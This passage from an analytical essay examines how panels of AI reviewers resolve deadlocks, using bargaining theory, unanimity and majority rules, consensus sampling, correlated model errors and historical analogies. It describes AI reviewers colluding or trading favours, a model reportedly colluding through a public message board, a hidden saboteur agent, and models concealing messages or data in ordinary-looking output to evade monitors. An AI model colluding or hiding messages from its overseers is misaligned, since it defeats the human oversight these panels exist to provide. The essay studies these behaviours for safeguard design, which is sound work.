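
*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limitation. It proposes a rule for when a discussion should stop. A majority in one round can vanish in the next as agents correct their mistakes, so the system waits until enough agents have settled on an answer that remains stable. On mathematical and general reasoning problems, it finished 1.2 to 20 times faster than other methods, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs. The design assumes that an agent that reads the others' reasoning can match the best answer among them. This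 is plausible for arithmetic, but A and C could understand each other's reasoning perfectly and still disagree about how much privacy is worth.

Newer models are much better at reaching agreement, even when agreeing can mean accepting a smaller payoff. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. Each agent earned 20 pence if everyone chose its preferred colour, 15 pence if everyone chose the other, and nothing otherwise. Agents could see only their neighbours' choices. ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached unanimity in 129 of 180 games. Under the same conditions, six open models from 2024 reached it in 2 of 1,080.

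ChatGPT's agents were less stubborn, followed the majority around them more closely, and told their neighbours what was happening elsewhere in the network. They still failed in all 30 games where the agents were in tight clusters and could not send messages. Once a cluster has settled on a colour, its members have little reason to switch.

Players lost little by giving way in this game, since the worse colour still earned them three quarters as much as the better one. Reviewer A is in a different position, because it prefers a deadlock at 30 days to a 60-day rule. Being ready to follow the majority wins this game, but it would be a serious fault in a reviewer whose job is to object.

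### Package deals

Reviewers who cannot persuade each other can still trade concessions. Suppose measure X lengthens the retention period from 30 to 40 days, and measure Y bars the police from using the data to investigate minor offences. The table gives each measure's value to A and C, where the present rules have a value of 0. B likes both measures.

| Proposal | Value to A | Value to C |
|---|---|---|
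| X alone | −1 | +3 |
| Y alone | +3 | −1 |
| X and Y together | +2 | +2 |

System A vetoes X and system C vetoes Y, but both accept X and Y together. Each accepts something it mildly opposes to get something it strongly wants. Political scientists call such trades *logrolling*. Adding issues to a decision can create new vetoes, as the warrant question did, but it can also make a deal possible.

Often several packages would be acceptable, and the reviewers have to choose one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule, now called the *Nash bargaining solution*. Let u be what a deal is worth to a reviewer and d what the default is worth to it. Among the deals that leave neither reviewer worse off than the default, the rule picks the one with the largest product of gains:

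(u_A − d_A) × (u_C − d_C)

The package of X and Y scores 2 × 2 = 4. A version with 45 days instead of 40, worth +1 to A and +2.5 to C, would score 1 × 2.5 = 2.5, so the rule would pick 40 days.

Nash proved that only his bargaining rule meets four conditions. The rule must never pick a deal when another would be better for both sides. It must treat parties in identical positions alike. Its result must not change if an option it would not have picked is removed, or if either party measures its gains in different units.

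The condition about units matters especially for AI systems, because nobody knows how to convert A's units of privacy into C's units of solved crime. Suppose C reported all its gains as numbers ten times as large. Adding up the gains would now favour the 45-day version, by 26 to 22, although nobody's preferences had changed. Multiplying them together would still favour 40 days, by 40 to 25. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also argues against adding up rescaled preferences, and suggests that Nash's solution may be a good *Schelling point*, an option that parties choose because each expects the others to choose it. Nash's solution measures gains from the default, so changing the default can change the deal.

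Models seem to be worse at writing a compromise than at accepting one. In *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026), three agents represented the person making a decision, the person most affected and a third party. All three agreed in 6% of debates when they had a fixed list of options, and in 9% when they could invent their own. They proposed many new options but rarely united behind one. A separate moderator model then wrote a compromise, which no agent rejected outright, but each wanted a different change. The moderator combined the requested changes into a single proposal and asked for a yes or no. Of the 100 debates, 82 reached this stage, and all three agents accepted the proposal in 78 of those 82.

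The jump from 6% to 95% overstates what the packages achieved. In the final vote the agents could no longer ask for amendments, so some may have accepted a text they would have preferred to change. The researchers also assigned the conflicting roles, as in the Santander experiment, and the same model played all three in each debate. Systems that differ in their values might be harder to satisfy. Still, the four rejections, out of 246 individual votes, all came from roles whose interests the compromise seriously damaged.

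Models can also agree often but make bad deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks and looked for efficient deals, which nobody could improve for one side without hurting the other. GPT-5.4 came close to one in only 14.5% of tasks and Claude in 21.2%. Deals that were both efficient and fair were rarer, at about 8% for each model.

### What blocks a deal

*Private information* can block a deal that would benefit everyone. Suppose C claims the 40-day package is worth almost nothing to it and holds out for 50 days. If A believes 50 days is C's true minimum, A may end the negotiation, and both lose the 2 points they could have had. A designer could limit this bluffing by publishing each reviewer's value profile, or by having someone other than the reviewer estimate what a proposal is worth to it. Either method would work only as well as the profile predicts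 what the reviewer wants.

A reviewer might also hide that it wants no deal at all. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated packages covering five issues, and a deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. The others kept trust scores for one another across negotiations and identified the saboteur within a few rounds of talks. Agreement did not rise significantly until the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores, which raised it by up to 23 percentage points.

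In the versions without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal 99.5% of the time with reasoning turned off, but in about two thirds of these deals, an agent accepted terms worse for it than no deal. With reasoning turned on, the model reached a deal 95.5% of the time, and an agent accepted such terms in only about 15% of deals. For a panel meant to stop bad proposals, the second result is much better, despite the additional deadlocks.

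*Unenforceable promises* prevent trades that take place over time. If A approves X this year in return for C's promise to approve Y next year, C will already have what it wanted when its turn comes. An AI reviewer's promise may be weaker than a politician's, because the developer could replace the reviewer with a new version before the promise falls due. The simplest solution is to put X and Y in the same law. If Y needs more time, the law could make X expire unless Y takes effect by a certain date.

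*Values that do not trade* are harder to deal with. The package works because A loses only 1 point from X, which Y can outweigh. If A thinks longer storage is simply wrong, neither Y nor better encryption can make up for it. Refusing to trade might be a good quality in a reviewer, since a system that would approve torture in exchange for enough benefits elsewhere is a poor safeguard against torture. But a reviewer that refuses such trades will need some way other than a deal to end its disputes.

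Finally, the systems may disagree about what makes a deal fair. Suppose A insists on equal gains and C on the largest total gain. Both may prefer either deal to none but still fail to reach one, because each refuses the other's choice. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) warns that this could happen to systems that developers train separately, and proposes agents that can adapt to more than one standard of fairness. Adopting Nash's rule in advance would also avoid the problem, if the reviewers' developers could agree on it.

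### Deals and collusion

Systems that can bargain with each other can also make bad deals. A and C could agree to overlook each other's misconduct, or to approve measures that give both of them more power. Even an honest deal can harm outsiders. Nash's product includes only the bargaining parties' gains, so a deal worth +2 to A and +2 to C would get the same score even if the public lost 10.

The worry has some basis in experience. Jones and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.6-sol because it had colluded through a public message board during a security breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, three models taking turns almost always agreed in the end, without intending to collude.

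A designer can permit some deals and make others difficult. The reviewers could be free to trade over the text of a proposal, but only in a recorded discussion, with every term written into the proposal itself. These rules would forbid promises to go easy on one another. A person or a reviewer outside the deal could also keep a veto on behalf of those the deal affects. Secret pacts face the same obstacles as good deals, since each side has to trust the other and no court will enforce the bargain.

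Banning private messages might not hinder agreement much. Jones and colleagues found that groups that sent more private messages were less likely to reach unanimity, both with ChatGPT and with Mistral Large. This is only a correlation, and groups that were already struggling to agree had more rounds to send messages in.

These precautions would probably stop casual collusion better than determined collusion. A public record is useful only if someone reads and understands it, and capable models might hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Very similar systems might not need to communicate, since each could predict the other's actions. Greater differences between the reviewers would make this silent cooperation harder, but would also make honest agreement harder.

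## What if disagreement means that nothing is done?

The simplest way to handle a disagreement is a default-to-inaction rule, under which an action goes ahead only if the required systems approve it. Such a rule always produces a result, because its designer has already decided what happens when the systems fail to agree. It works well when doing nothing is harmless, but often doing nothing causes harm. Somebody also has to decide what counts as doing nothing.

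### The case for stopping

Stopping when reviewers disagree prevents the proposed action from doing harm. It requires no arbiter with the power to overrule the others, and the system can stop without determining which side is right. An attacker who wants a harmful action approved also has to corrupt every reviewer. If the attacker has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of three reviewers, the chance of corrupting all three is one in a thousand.

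AI companies already rely on refusal to some extent in single models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have and lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make a biological weapon. These limits restrict only Claude's own actions, so Claude can always respect all of them at once by refusing. The constitution adds that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects, and that too much caution has real drawbacks.

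OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow instructions unless a request falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer. It recommends controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds to limit the damage from honest mistakes. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that agents should fill in the missing details of a task while carefully controlling side effects. It has since revised the *Model Spec*, including on October 29, 2026, when it clarified its guidance on human intent and oversight, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

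So neither company treats inaction as the right answer to every doubt. A rule that a panel must be unanimous is stricter than either document, because one reviewer's doubt stops the whole panel from acting.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) turns the idea into an exact procedure for models that produce text or images. The procedure is meant for harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The designer has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R.

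1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Work out how likely each of the k models was to produce that same answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer fails, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain, which means giving no answer at all.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If their probabilities for an answer are 4%, 5% and 6%, the procedure accepts it with probability 4.5/5, or 90%. If a malicious model produces an answer with a hidden flaw, which it had a 9% chance of writing and the other two each had a 0.01% chance of writing, the procedure accepts it only about 0.3% of the time. An unusually brilliant answer from an honest model would be rejected in the same way. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because the one model likely to write such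 an answer might be the malicious one.

The guarantee is that

risk of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

In each round, the chance of producing and accepting a particular answer equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. That average can't exceed the average over any group of s models, including the s safest. So each round is at most as risky as the s safest models are on average, and R rounds are at most R times as risky. If the s safest models produce something unsafe once in a million answers on average and R is 10, the group does so at most once in 100,000, whatever the other models do.

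This holds for every definition of "unsafe", so, unlike in Mohsen and Naumov's model of mutual oversight, the models don't have to agree on what counts as harm. But it gives little protection against outcomes that only one model classes as unsafe. Suppose reviewer A classes any period above 30 days as harmful, and B and C would always choose a period longer than that. With s = 2, the two safest models by A's definition are A and either B or C. Their average risk is 50%, and ten times that is above 100%, so it sets no effective limit. Setting s to 1 would protect A fully, but then any single model, including a malicious one, could force the group to abstain every time.

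### How often the group stays silent

The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1−Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round ends in an accepted answer. Z measures the overlap between the models. It is calculated by averaging the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to each possible answer, then adding up these averages over all answers. If the models are identical, Z is 1. If no two models can give the same answer and s is less than the number of models, k, then Z is 0, because at least s models assign each answer a probability of 0.

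With 10 rounds (R = 10) and Z = 0.3, the group abstains about 3% of the time. If Z falls to 0.05, it abstains about 60% of the time. Getting back to 3% would then take about 70 rounds, which would raise the limit on risk from 10 times the risk of the safest models to 70 times.

Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 picture prompts, with three sources that all used the image model Janus-Pro-7B. One source hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never produced one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. These conditions were very favourable because the two honest sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. Z was about 0.5 only because the third source shared almost nothing with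 them.

There is also a limit on how much information a malicious model can hide in each answer. With R = 10, the limit is about 3.5 bits, and the card number takes 67 bits. An attacker could still spread the number over about twenty answers.

Choosing models for their differences makes them unlikely to fail in the same way, but it usually also reduces their overlap. If A always answers "10 days", B "40 days" and C "60 days", Z is 0 for s = 2 and the group abstains however many rounds it gets. Even models that share a training method can have very little overlap in long texts, because small habits, such as a preference for one kind of punctuation, can add up. Overlap is easier to get when the answer is short and comes from a fixed list, so a panel that votes yes or no on a finished proposal will abstain far less often than one that has to write the law together.

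A designer can also make the models' answers overlap more. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a small, trusted model could write the answer using short hints from several large models. The large models might also act as gatekeepers, judging whether the answer is valid. They would no longer need the same writing habits, but if their values differed, they could still disagree about whether to approve the answer.

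*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention altogether. Its version runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it shortlists the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the most support from the models that rate it highest. The limit on risk then becomes

R × average risk of the safe models + (1−Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that this last-resort answer is unsafe. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows, and reports that the method was safer than the original in its experiments. But the term is small only if the models overlap enough for the number of rounds available. With R = 10 and Z = 0.05, about 60% of requests reach the last resort. If a tenth of those answers are unsafe, the extra risk is 6%, thousands of times the one in 100,000 from before. The users get an answer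 every time, but they lose the protection of silence in exactly the cases where the models disagree most.

### The default is a choice

When a system abstains, the user simply gets no answer. When the reviewers of the retention law fail to agree, however, the police still have to keep the data for some period, and the legislature has to specify how long. The current default of 30 days lies inside the gridlock interval, but other defaults lead to different laws.

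| Period if the reviewers do not agree | Periods that all three prefer to it | Result if A makes the only offer | If B does | If C does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 days (the power lapses) | Between 0 and 20 | 10 | Just under 20 | Just under 20 |
| 90 days | Between 30 and 90 | Just over 30 | 40 | 60 |

If the power lapses without an agreement, A gains no matter who makes the offer. A dislikes 0 days much less than the others do, so they have to make concessions to it, and the agreed period is always under 20 days. If the period instead reverts to 90 days, C gains or ends up almost where it was, and A never does better than at present. B gets its ideal of 40 days if it makes the offer, but 60 days if C does, which is worse for B than the present 30.

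The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this power of the proposer in the late 1970s, using school budgets. An official proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount fixed in advance. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. The official can get almost $12 million if the fallback is $8 million, and almost $15 million if the fallback is $5 million. An official who wants a large budget therefore benefits from a fallback far below what the voters want, because they will accept a larger budget to avoid it.

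For the same reason, a default can hurt the side it appears to favour. Suppose the legislature, hoping to help the police, sets the default at 110 days. C now prefers anything between 10 and 110 days to the default. If A makes the only offer, it can propose just over 10 days, which is almost exactly its ideal, and C will accept.

These results assume that the reviewers know each other's preferences and that nobody can make a counteroffer. Real reviewers might reject a slightly better offer on principle or hold out for a second round. Choosing the proposer at random for each review would stop any one reviewer from always having the advantage, but the default would still limit what each could get. A legislature that picks the default has already settled much of the outcome, so a panel that looks neutral can be strongly biased.

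### When nothing is the wrong thing to do

Inaction can lead to deaths. Suppose a bomb goes off in the capital, and the phone records from the day the bombers bought their materials are 30 days old and due to be deleted overnight. The police ask to keep them. B and C agree, but A refuses, so the records are deleted. If a second bomb goes off the next week, the panel's failure to act may have led to deaths just as surely as a bad decision could have. A default-to-inaction rule protects against harm from actions but not harm from delay, so it suits decisions that can wait. Letting the police bypass the panel in an emergency would help, but whoever can declare an emergency would then hold much of the panel's power.

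It is also unclear what inaction means here. A computer deletes old records every night, so "do nothing" could mean letting the deletion continue or switching it off. Both readings are reasonable, and A and C would each choose the one they prefer. The same problem comes up whenever a process is already running. Stopping is safe for a train whose signals fail but not for an aeroplane in mid-air, and an AI agent that halts while moving a hospital's files between two systems may leave both unusable.

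The legislature can avoid this by specifying what happens by default, instead of calling the default inaction. For example, it could require the police to keep disputed records but bar anyone from searching them until the reviewers decide. This would preserve the evidence in the bombing case with little loss of privacy. However, C might then start disputes just to keep records longer, and it would gain most if the disputes were never resolved.

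Doing nothing when reviewers disagree is a general weakness of these rules, because someone who likes the default only has to prevent an agreement. An interested party could add a clause that it knows one reviewer will reject, or hide text in a proposal that makes one model misread it. Requiring all three reviewers to agree protects the panel from bad actions, but it also makes proposals easier to block. The attacker who had a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting all three reviewers has a 27% chance of corrupting at least one, which is enough to block everything.

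### The Polish parliament

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth had such a rule, the *liberum veto*, from the middle of the seventeenth century until the late eighteenth. Any member of its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session by objecting, which also cancelled every law the session had already passed. The justification was that all nobles were equal, so a majority had no right to impose a law on even one region's deputy.

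At first, an objection under the rule struck out only a single law, and other deputies often persuaded or frightened the objector into backing down. Later the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one whole, so one objection could defeat them all. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session before it had finished its work, and in 1688 a session ended before its proceedings had begun. Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, 32 of them because of the veto.

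Russia and Prussia wanted a weak neighbour, so they bribed deputies to veto reforms. Over some thirty years around the reign of Augustus III (1734–1763), only one session passed any legislation. Provincial assemblies and great landowners ran the country in the meantime. Similarly, when an AI panel is stuck, people who need decisions will get them somewhere else, probably from someone with fewer checks.

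Many historians count the veto among the main causes of the Commonwealth's decline, though 21 of the 53 failures had other causes. Its defenders credit it with restraining the kings and protecting religious tolerance when much of Europe had neither limited government nor religious peace. In 1791 a Sejm meeting under special rules that suspended the veto adopted a constitution with majority rule, which removed the easiest way to paralyse the state. Majority rule could not protect the state from a stronger neighbour, however, and two years later another Sejm with the veto suspended approved the second partition of the country under pressure from Russia.

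The Polish veto was much more destructive than it had to be because one objection cancelled a whole session's work and the default left the country too weak to defend itself. The designer of an AI panel can avoid the first problem by limiting each objection to one proposal. The second is harder to avoid because it requires a default that people can tolerate for years.

### A fallback for AI chips

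In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider the default in detail for a proposed system of international control over AI chips. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that enforces agreed rules, for instance on how developers may train powerful models. Changing the rules would require a digital signature from every *approver*. The approvers would probably be a few major states or blocs.

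The rules would also expire, for example after three months, so that no country could keep using an outdated version. In the simplest design, a chip locks down if its rules expire before the approvers have signed new ones. This would give every approver enormous power, because a state could refuse to sign until the others met its demands. Worse, a state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's.

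To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules when they can't all agree on new ones. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state might publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If it took two out of three, two states could threaten the third with a shutdown. Chips that prove which version of the rules they are running would make the secret extension harder, though a state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing.

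Extending the old rules makes the meaning of inaction ambiguous again. The police can't do anything new when the reviewers of the retention law disagree, but AI developers can carry on as before when the approvers of a new safety rule disagree. In the second case, requiring unanimity protects the developers' freedom to act, and as Aarne and Petrie point out, the approver most willing to take risks effectively sets the limit for everyone.

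Their other remedy is a *baseline ruleset*, a restrictive set of rules to which chips revert when the current ones expire. Chips could always run small computations, and perhaps also models that the authorities had already confirmed to be safe, but research on the most advanced AI would stop. Aarne and Petrie compare the ruleset to a bill of rights, because no later rule could take these uses away. A refusal to sign would then do much less damage, and hospitals or businesses that depended on approved models could keep working. They warn that a baseline ruleset would be technically very hard to build into the first versions of such chips.

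A tolerable fallback also reduces the pressure to agree. If the retention law reverted to 20 days after a failed review, the police would still have some data and nobody could win concessions by threatening to block a deal. But 20 days is inside the gridlock interval, so A would veto any increase and the fallback would remain the law for as long as the three reviewers kept their values. A fallback of 0 days would force them to negotiate, but it would give A a stronger bargaining position and leave the police with no data if the talks failed.

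## Can a majority of AI systems decide?

A majority vote would end the deadlock over the 30-day rule, because a single reviewer could no longer block a change. The majority is more likely to make the right choice if the reviewers make different mistakes, but current AI models often make the same ones. Majority rule also favors anyone who can add voters.

### The 30-day rule under majority vote

The mathematician Kenneth May gave a well-known argument for majority rule in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists his four conditions for a rule that chooses between two options:

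1. The rule works for every possible combination of votes.
2. It treats all voters equally, so the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots.
3. It treats both options equally, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
4. It responds to votes. If an option is winning or tied and another voter switches to it, it wins.

May proved that majority rule meets all four conditions and that no other rule does. Unanimity fails the third, because one vote is enough to keep the 30-day rule and any other period needs three. Qualified majorities that protect a default fail it too, which may be a good reason to reject the condition. Criminal courts don't treat "guilty" and "innocent" equally, and someone who thinks more surveillance needs special justification won't want the two sides treated equally here either.

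Under majority rule, B and C can replace the 30-day rule with any period between 30 and 50 days, since both prefer all of those to 30. Suppose C proposes 49 and wins. A and B both prefer anything between 31 and 49, so they can replace it with 32, and then B and C can replace that with 47. Each successful proposal is closer to 40 than the last. Once the period is 40 days, A and B vote down anything longer and B and C vote down anything shorter, so only 40 is stable. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite beats every other option if the number of voters is odd, the options lie on a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from the voter's ideal.

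So B gets its ideal period, and A, the reviewer that gives privacy the most weight, loses its veto. The result is the same whether A's ideal is 10 days or zero. But the law depends heavily on which reviewers are chosen. Replacing B with a reviewer whose ideal is 55 days would change the stable period to 55 days, and instead replacing A with one whose ideal is 70 would change it to 60.

Majority rule also ignores how much each reviewer cares. B and C could each gain slightly from a change that A considers a disaster. Weighting votes in proportion to each reviewer's stake would produce the greatest total benefit, but that requires a common unit for measuring privacy and solved crimes, which the reviewers don't have.

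### When the majority is more reliable than its members

In 1785, the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet gave a different argument, based on getting the right answer. His jury theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, that every voter has the same chance p of choosing it, that p is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With three voters, that chance is p²(3 − 2p), so three reviewers that are each right 95% of the time produce a correct majority 99.3% of the time. If p is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches zero as the group grows.

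The theorem applies only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the group decides. It could apply to the reviewers' votes on how many investigations used old data, or on whether a proposal breaks an existing law. It is less clear that there is a correct answer to how much privacy is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a standard society had settled beforehand would be enough, even without objective moral facts. Without such a standard, a vote may still be fair, but it isn't evidence that the winning side is right.

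Suppose that some proposals really are harmful and others good, and that each of three reviewers independently misjudges 5% of both kinds.

| Approvals needed | Harmful proposals approved | Good proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

Under unanimity, one mistaken reviewer can block a good proposal, but a harmful proposal passes only if all three reviewers make a mistake, which has a probability of 0.05³. Majority rule makes far fewer mistakes overall, but it approves 58 times as many harmful proposals as unanimity does.

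The better rule depends on how common harmful proposals are and how bad it is to approve one. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, unanimity is better than a majority only when approving a harmful one is more than 19 times as bad as blocking a good one. If one proposal in ten is harmful, approving a harmful one has to be more than 171 times as bad. Wrongly approving a military strike might be that bad, but wrongly approving an extra ten days of phone records probably wouldn't be.

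These figures assume that each reviewer votes according to its own findings, but a reviewer may have a reason not to. Under unanimity, a reviewer's vote changes the result only if the other two approve. Suppose good and harmful proposals are equally common, and a reviewer finds a proposal harmful. If two equally reliable, independent reviewers have approved it, the proposal is still 95% likely to be good. A reviewer whose goal is a correct panel decision would therefore approve it. If all three reasoned this way, none would ever object. A designer can tell the reviewers to report only their own findings, and can plant harmful proposals to check whether they do.

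### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Voters can make the same mistakes without communicating. If the police leave something out of a case file, everyone who reads the file may reach the same wrong conclusion. AI models also share much of their training data and many of their training methods.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. He then calculated how many independent voters would carry as much information as the panel:

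effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. With nine judges and an r of 0.391, the panel had 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs. In a simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses were right on about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On a second dataset, Claude alone scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

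Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people who labelled the sentences often disagreed too. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel had only about two effective votes on another test, where the judges picked the better of two responses and were right 93% of the time.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired responses. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. Three independent judges with the same accuracy would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time, but these judges' majority vote was correct 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety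 dataset, the judges averaged 71% accuracy individually, and their majority vote was correct 68% of the time.

The same pattern appears in other kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote a model that was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Forecasting is an unusually hard test of independence, because when an unlikely event happens, nearly every forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from other research,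 so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Buying models from different companies seems to help only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. Kohli found correlations only slightly higher within a developer (about 0.44) than across developers (0.39), and each of his three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.43 across six labs, though on only 41 questions. Using several suppliers still makes sense as a precaution against one company having secretly made its model loyal to itself, but it is weak protection against honest mistakes.

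*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-trading calls by three models, analyses what shared errors do to a vote of three. Its model gives each case its own difficulty, which affects all the voters equally. The chance that the majority is right is then

p × [p + r(1 − p)] × [3 − r − 2p(1 − r)] / (1 + r)

When r is 0 this equals Condorcet's figure, and when r is 1 it is just p, the accuracy of a single voter. In the trading data r was 0.96, so the three models were worth 1.03 votes. If the three reviewers still err 5% of the time, but with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found, the earlier table changes to this:

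| Approvals needed | Harmful proposals approved | Good proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 8.4% | 2.1% |

When reviewers share blind spots, a majority is barely better than one reviewer. Requiring unanimity still approves the fewest harmful proposals, but about 170 times as many as it would with independent reviewers. It also blocks fewer good proposals than it would with independent reviewers, so shared blind spots can make a panel appear to run more smoothly.

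A much larger panel would not solve the problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as checking computer code and verifying claims. On their measure, which differs somewhat from Kohli's, openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. If every voter were right 95% of the time, a majority vote of an infinitely large panel with that correlation would still be wrong in about 1.7% of cases, more often than a majority vote of three independent voters.

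Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it looks if errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. For example, an attacker might write a harmful proposal to exploit a flaw that all the reviewers share. The proposal would get every vote, while an ordinary good proposal might lose a vote to a random mistake.

They advise measuring the errors on cases with known answers, then choosing the number of required approvals. On new cases from the same tasks, setting this number according to how serious each kind of mistake was reduced losses by about 13% compared with always using a majority. Also accounting for correlations raised the reduction only to about 16%.

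### Two frozen sensors

A 2014 airliner incident showed how a faulty majority can overrule a correct minority. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* identifies the flight as Lufthansa 1829, from Bilbao to Munich. The aircraft had three sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings met the air. If that angle gets too large, the wings stall.

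According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, two of the three sensors froze about eight minutes after take-off and kept reporting roughly 4.5 degrees. The flight computers compared all three readings and rejected any that differed too much from the average. The frozen sensors were the first two, and as long as both passed this test, the computers used only their readings.

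The computers also had an automatic protection against stalling, which took over once the angle passed a threshold. As the aircraft sped up, that threshold fell below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working, because it disagreed with the other two.

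The captain levelled off by pulling his control stick all the way back, and then had to keep pulling. Technicians on the ground, exchanging text messages with the crew, first suggested switching off the unit connected to the third sensor, which did nothing. After looking at the readings again, they realised that the first two sensors might be stuck. The crew switched off the second sensor's unit, which disabled the protection, and the aircraft landed with all 109 people unhurt.

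All three sensors were the same part from the same manufacturer and flew through the same cold air, so a fourth might have frozen as well. The technicians found the fault by asking why the readings were stuck. They could not have found it by counting sensors. For an AI panel, this is a reason to keep a dissenting reviewer's explanation on file and to be wary of any rule that removes a reviewer for disagreeing too often.

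### Votes that contradict each other

Majority voting can also fail when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the reviewers must choose among three packages. One keeps the current 30 days with a routine warrant, another allows 45 days with a routine warrant, and the third allows 45 days but requires a senior judge to approve each search.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
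| Reviewer A | 30 days, routine | 45 days, judge | 45 days, routine |
| Reviewer B | 45 days, judge | 45 days, routine | 30 days, routine |
| Reviewer C | 45 days, routine | 30 days, routine | 45 days, judge |

All three rankings make sense. C, for example, wants longer storage but thinks that waiting for a senior judge would slow the police too much. A and C prefer 30 days to 45 days with a judge. A and B prefer 45 days with a judge to 45 days with a routine warrant. But B and C prefer 45 days with a routine warrant to 30 days. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever package is in force, two reviewers want to replace it.

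If the rules allow only two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining package, the package held back until the second vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can pick the result. Black's theorem ruled out such a cycle when the only question was the number of days, but the choice now also involves warrants.

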